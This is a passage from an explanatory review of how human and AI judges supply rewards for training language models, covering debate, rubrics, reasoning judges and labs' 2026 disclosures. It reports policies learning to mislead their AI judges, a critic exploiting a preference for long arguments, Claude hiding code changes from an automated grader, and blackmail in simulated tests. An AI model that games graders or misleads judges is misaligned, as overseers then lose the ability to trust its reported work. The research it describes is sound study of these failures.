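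Another group's accuracy rose from 52.0 per cent to 63.0 per cent after they read debates, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Discussing the debates with other participants added no further improvement. Together, the results suggest that debate has a modest benefit. Combining several people's judgements by a confidence-weighted vote gave the best result, 65.3 per cent, up from 45.8 per cent before the debate.

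People were more often right after a debate when they were confident in their judgement. Judgements they made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judgements. A developer could therefore keep the confident judgements as labels and send the rest to an expert.

These results don't show complementarity. Five language models that saw no debate each answered between 85 and 93 per cent of the same questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method beat an adviser that argued for its own chosen answer. Carro and colleagues' study doesn't provide such a test, because its single adviser argued for an assigned side.

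Experiments with AI judges suggest that an opponent's criticism is useful when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. The critic clearly helped the judge in the three pairs that met both conditions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly reported the disagreement without checking it. Human judges may well need the same conditions, and the freelancers who researched points of surgery show how hard checking can be for someone without the background.

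### Does the trained policy improve?

More accurate labels help reward learning only if they produce a better policy. An assisted judge could be right more often on a fixed set of questions and still have a weakness that a policy learns to exploit.

The experiments with people described above measured only their judgements, not the performance of models trained on them. Anthropic listed the lack of further training among the limits of its 2022 study. OpenAI's 2021 book-summarising model is a partial exception, since its raters relied on the model's own lower-level summaries and people who had read the whole books scored the results. But the researchers didn't train a comparison policy on unassisted judgements of whole books, so we can't tell from the study how much the assistance contributed.

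The closest thing to a full test uses an AI judge instead of a human one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, while a weaker Gemini model judged whether each final answer was right. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique written by the same model that wrote the solution. That model earned more reward for its critique when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

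Without the critic, the policy learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent, then fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between training without it and training on correct answers. Staying near the peak for longer matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

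The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time. The researchers had to penalise critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 150 or lower, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors in full. People often favour long answers too, so a critic trained against human judges could learn to do the same. Repeating the experiment with people would also be expensive, because the judge gave eight separate verdicts on every solution.

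Sampura Research, a non-profit founded in 2026 by former Google DeepMind researchers with an initial grant of $11 million, aims to bring human judgement back into this work. It plans to spend its first six months building more accurate judges out of people, AI systems or both, and ranking them on a wide range of tasks. It then intends to study how AI companies could use these judges to train, evaluate and monitor their most advanced models. Ranking the judges will require cases where people agree on the right verdict. Agreement is straightforward for factual errors but harder for questions such as whether a companion chatbot has made someone too dependent on it.

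## When can AI judgements stand in for human ones?

A training run of 1,200 steps with 1,024 answers per step needs over 1.2 million rewards. A person spending ten minutes on each answer would need about a century of full-time work, so even ordinary RLHF uses a reward model for most of the judging. Developers can go further and use an AI judge, a language model that evaluates another model's output, to provide the labels for training the reward model or to provide the rewards directly. People then contribute their judgement in other ways, such as by writing the standard that the AI judge applies.

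### Comparisons by written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harm. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The chatbot answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using one of the principles, rewrote them and was trained on the new versions. It then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose between them using a random principle from the list, such as one favouring the less harmful answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the chatbot further.

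An AI judge can also attach a probability to its judgement. If it gives the first answer an 80 per cent chance of being less harmful, the label in the cross-entropy loss can be 0.8 instead of 1. When the reward model predicts 73.1 per cent, the gradient on the first answer's reward is then 0.069 in size instead of 0.269. The reward gap stops growing when the prediction reaches 80 per cent.

People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness, so the AI judge replaced them only on harmlessness. Changing one sentence of a constitution can change many labels, so writing one is an efficient way to use human judgement. But a general principle leaves many cases undecided. For example, "Choose the less harmful answer" doesn't settle whether frank information about drug doses protects users or endangers them, so the judge's decision depends on its earlier training.

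### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric can be much more specific, because it can list what a good answer to one particular question contains. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. In one version of their method, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

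reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls have a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake described.

One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction. The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. Suppose answer A does the calculation carefully and recommends the full 780 without a warning, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation and the patient's details.

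| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says what the blood values indicate | 0.3 | Yes | No |
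| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward, even though every criterion is sensible. The difference is tiny, but the training algorithm can magnify it. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contained only these two answers, A would get +1 and B −1, as if their rewards had been 1 and 0. A doctor who noticed the problem could double the weight of the dose criterion, which would change the rewards to 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B.

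Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. They got the best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. A judge that scores the answer as a whole can mark it down heavily for a dangerous dose, but it's harder to tell how the judge weighed the criteria.

They also tested who should write the rubric, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained policies on 3,500 conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

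| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did as well as human ones when the AI had a good answer to work from. People can therefore write a reference answer instead of a rubric, and an expert may find the answer easier to write. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* similarly found that references written by people can make even strong AI judges more accurate.

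AI-written lists of pitfalls were less useful, since leaving them out made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty predicting which mistakes will be common or serious, and that this often takes a specialist's experience. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o mini judged the answers both during training and in the final test, so a policy that had learned to produce answers GPT-4o mini rates highly would have scored well even if those answers weren't good. The physicians' criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it.

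Rubrics also need maintenance. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses them to select training data for programming agents, calls rubric design "largely manual". A policy can also learn to satisfy the criteria without getting better, as happened with the rubrics that Ye and Benton built from expert comments.

### Judges that reason before they score

Developers often train a generative reward model, which reasons in words before it gives a verdict, by rewarding verdicts that match a trusted label. For scores from 0 to 9, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used

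reward = 1 − (judge's score − trusted score)² / 81

If the trusted score is 5, a judge that gives 7 earns 0.95 and one that gives 9 earns 0.80. A verdict in the wrong format earns −1.

This reward depends only on the verdict, so the judge can earn it despite bad reasoning, most easily when there are only two possible verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter judge gave a flawed critique and still chose the right answer in 44 per cent of cases. In mathematics, where lucky guesses are much less likely, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

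Human critiques can help to correct this. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, even a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 73 to 92 per cent accuracy in assessing whether a judge's critique was sound when it was given a human critique for comparison.

### Training against an AI judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether reasoning makes a judge more useful in training. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from about 164,000 of these scores. Some predicted the score immediately, while others learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then trained with the reward described above. The researchers then trained three small language models against these judges.

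On a fixed set of answers, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the reference judge to a similar degree. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. A developer who relied on this test would have picked the larger judge.

In training, however, every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge exploited it. The policies' rewards rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this over-optimisation, but neither they nor a drift penalty prevented it. Rubrics written by the reference judge raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement to 89.7, but policies still exploited it.

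Policies trained with the reasoning judges kept scoring higher with the reference judge, but only when the reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason from rewards alone agreed with the reference almost as often (85.1), yet policies exploited it. Longer reasoning also helped. Policies scored higher, on average, when judges wrote about 980 tokens before each verdict than when they wrote 200 or 43.

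The good scores were partly false. When the researchers read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it had learned a consistent way of misleading the judge about their quality. It still misled the reference judge after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target the problem. It also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark with different prompts and a different scoring method. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time, which ranked the policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5.

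Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good. OpenAI made both the reference judge and GPT-4.1, which may explain some of their shared weakness, but the judge used in training was a version of Alibaba's Qwen and rewarded the same outputs. Reasoning did bring the small judge closer to the reference judge, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is useless. The policy then exploited a flaw in the reference judge itself.

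Commercial training has had similar problems. In its October summary of its models, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude sometimes hid code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. When Anthropic later asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise records of these sessions, without asking about the changes, the model mentioned them 96.2 per cent of the time. This is reassuring about the model's honesty after training, but the grader had still missed the changes.

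### Extending human labels to millions of pairs

AI judges can also learn from a small number of careful human judgements and apply what they learn to far more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets. The pairs already had labels, but many came from AI models and nobody had checked them.

People first verified the labels on a small set of pairs. They could search the web, consult AI systems and have code run, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then looked for pairs on which their current reward model disagreed with the human labels or was unsure. They retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked data for each wrong prediction, four for a correct prediction with 60 per cent confidence, and one for a correct prediction with 90 per cent confidence. Several language models labelled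 the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples.

Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. A second stage, with no human involvement, checked the remaining pairs against the language models and two reward models, one of them trained only on human-verified labels. The researchers ultimately kept 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 per cent for the best earlier open model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters.

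The researchers measured what people contributed in the first round:

- Having language models filter the new data by themselves raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance.
- Having people filter it raised the score by 2.3 points.
- Giving the language models human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved without examples.

A separate test compared ways of organising the human work. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding AI-written notes on what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which included search engines and AI tools, increased it to 3.2. The three groups of data differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The 3.2-point gain came from people who had good tools and strict instructions, so it reflects assisted evaluation as much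 as human judgement.

In an earlier version of the dataset, training on 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while training on about 290,000 checked pairs was enough to beat the previous best. The researchers acknowledge that AI filtering may have done so poorly partly because of the language models available in 2025. Better AI judges could narrow the 2.3-point gap, so it is not a fixed measure of what people add.

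### What people still contribute

AI judgement is cheaper than human judgement. Wang and colleagues give a price of $2 per million tokens for GPT-5 mini, so a verdict with a thousand tokens of reasoning costs about 0.2 cents, plus the cost of reading the answers. A ten-minute comparison by a physician costs at least $22, or about 11,000 times as much. But AI judging takes a lot of computing over a whole training run. Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many machines for their reasoning judges as for training the policy, and a judge that compared answers in pairs made training take about six times as long.

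Consistency is a weaker reason to replace human judges with an AI than it looks. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it applies the same standard all week, but if it makes the same mistake every time, the policy can learn to exploit that mistake. Random human errors are less of a problem because they mostly cancel out over many labels.

AI judges are also more accurate than typical raters on some tasks, as in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. It makes little sense to keep typical raters on such tasks just because they are human, except for cases where routing by the AI's confidence shows that they do better.

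However, a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to the errors that a policy will find. An AI judge may share the policy's blind spots, especially if both are copies of one model, and it will then reward the mistakes they share, however carefully it reasons. People make different mistakes, so a modest amount of human checking can be valuable even when the AI is more accurate overall. The researchers at Meta and Yale read their policy's outputs and discovered that it was misleading the judges.

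Such checks can be small if the problem is common. If a policy misleads the judge in 30 per cent of its answers, a person who reads ten at random has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one misleading answer. If it does so in 1 per cent, reading a hundred gives only a 63 per cent chance. The reader also has to recognise the problem, which people often failed to do in Wen and colleagues' experiments, so checking difficult work may need an expert or good tools.

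Some judgements depend on what people want. An AI judge can predict that most patients would like a short explanation, but a particular patient may want every detail. After a doctor explains how risky an operation is, the patient decides whether the benefit is worth the risk. A model could learn to predict these choices quite well, but developers still need to ask people, because a prediction is right only if it matches what the person would choose. People can state such preferences in advance in constitutions and rubrics, which an AI judge can then apply many times. Developers shouldn't leave the judge to decide whose preferences count or how to settle conflicts between them.

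### What laboratories reported in 2026

The leading laboratories describe the kinds of feedback they use, but not the balance between human and AI feedback. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, comes closest to disclosing it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself now judges answers using rubrics, and training improves its judging and answering together. The company says this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but gives no number. Using one network for both jobs lets the judge benefit from everything the policy learns, but makes it more likely to share the policy's mistakes.

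Anthropic has moved away from relying mainly on chat feedback for alignment. *Teaching Claude why* (2026) says that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training used standard chat-based RLHF data, which didn't include tasks where the model uses tools. Anthropic now thinks this is largely why the training failed to prevent misconduct, such as blackmail, in simulated tests. It has since added documents about Claude's constitution, examples of good answers to difficult questions, and more varied training environments.

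Explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better than showing the behaviour alone. In one experiment, training on examples in which Claude behaved well reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. After Anthropic rewrote the examples to include Claude's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent. This approach uses the constitution as training material as well as a standard for judging the model's answers, so what people write can shape the policy without being turned into a reward first.

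OpenAI and Google say less. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes material from users, human trainers and researchers. It credits part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't say there whether people or models do the grading. Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" alongside reinforcement learning data in a July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has the same list.

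A published percentage of human labels would be hard to interpret. In the Skywork project, people checked a small set of labels that guided the selection of 26 million pairs, and in Constitutional AI a few written principles set the standard for every harmlessness label. Counting labels would make the human contribution look negligible in both. It would be more useful to know who wrote the criteria, how often people check the AI judge's verdicts on the latest policy's answers, and what happens when they disagree.
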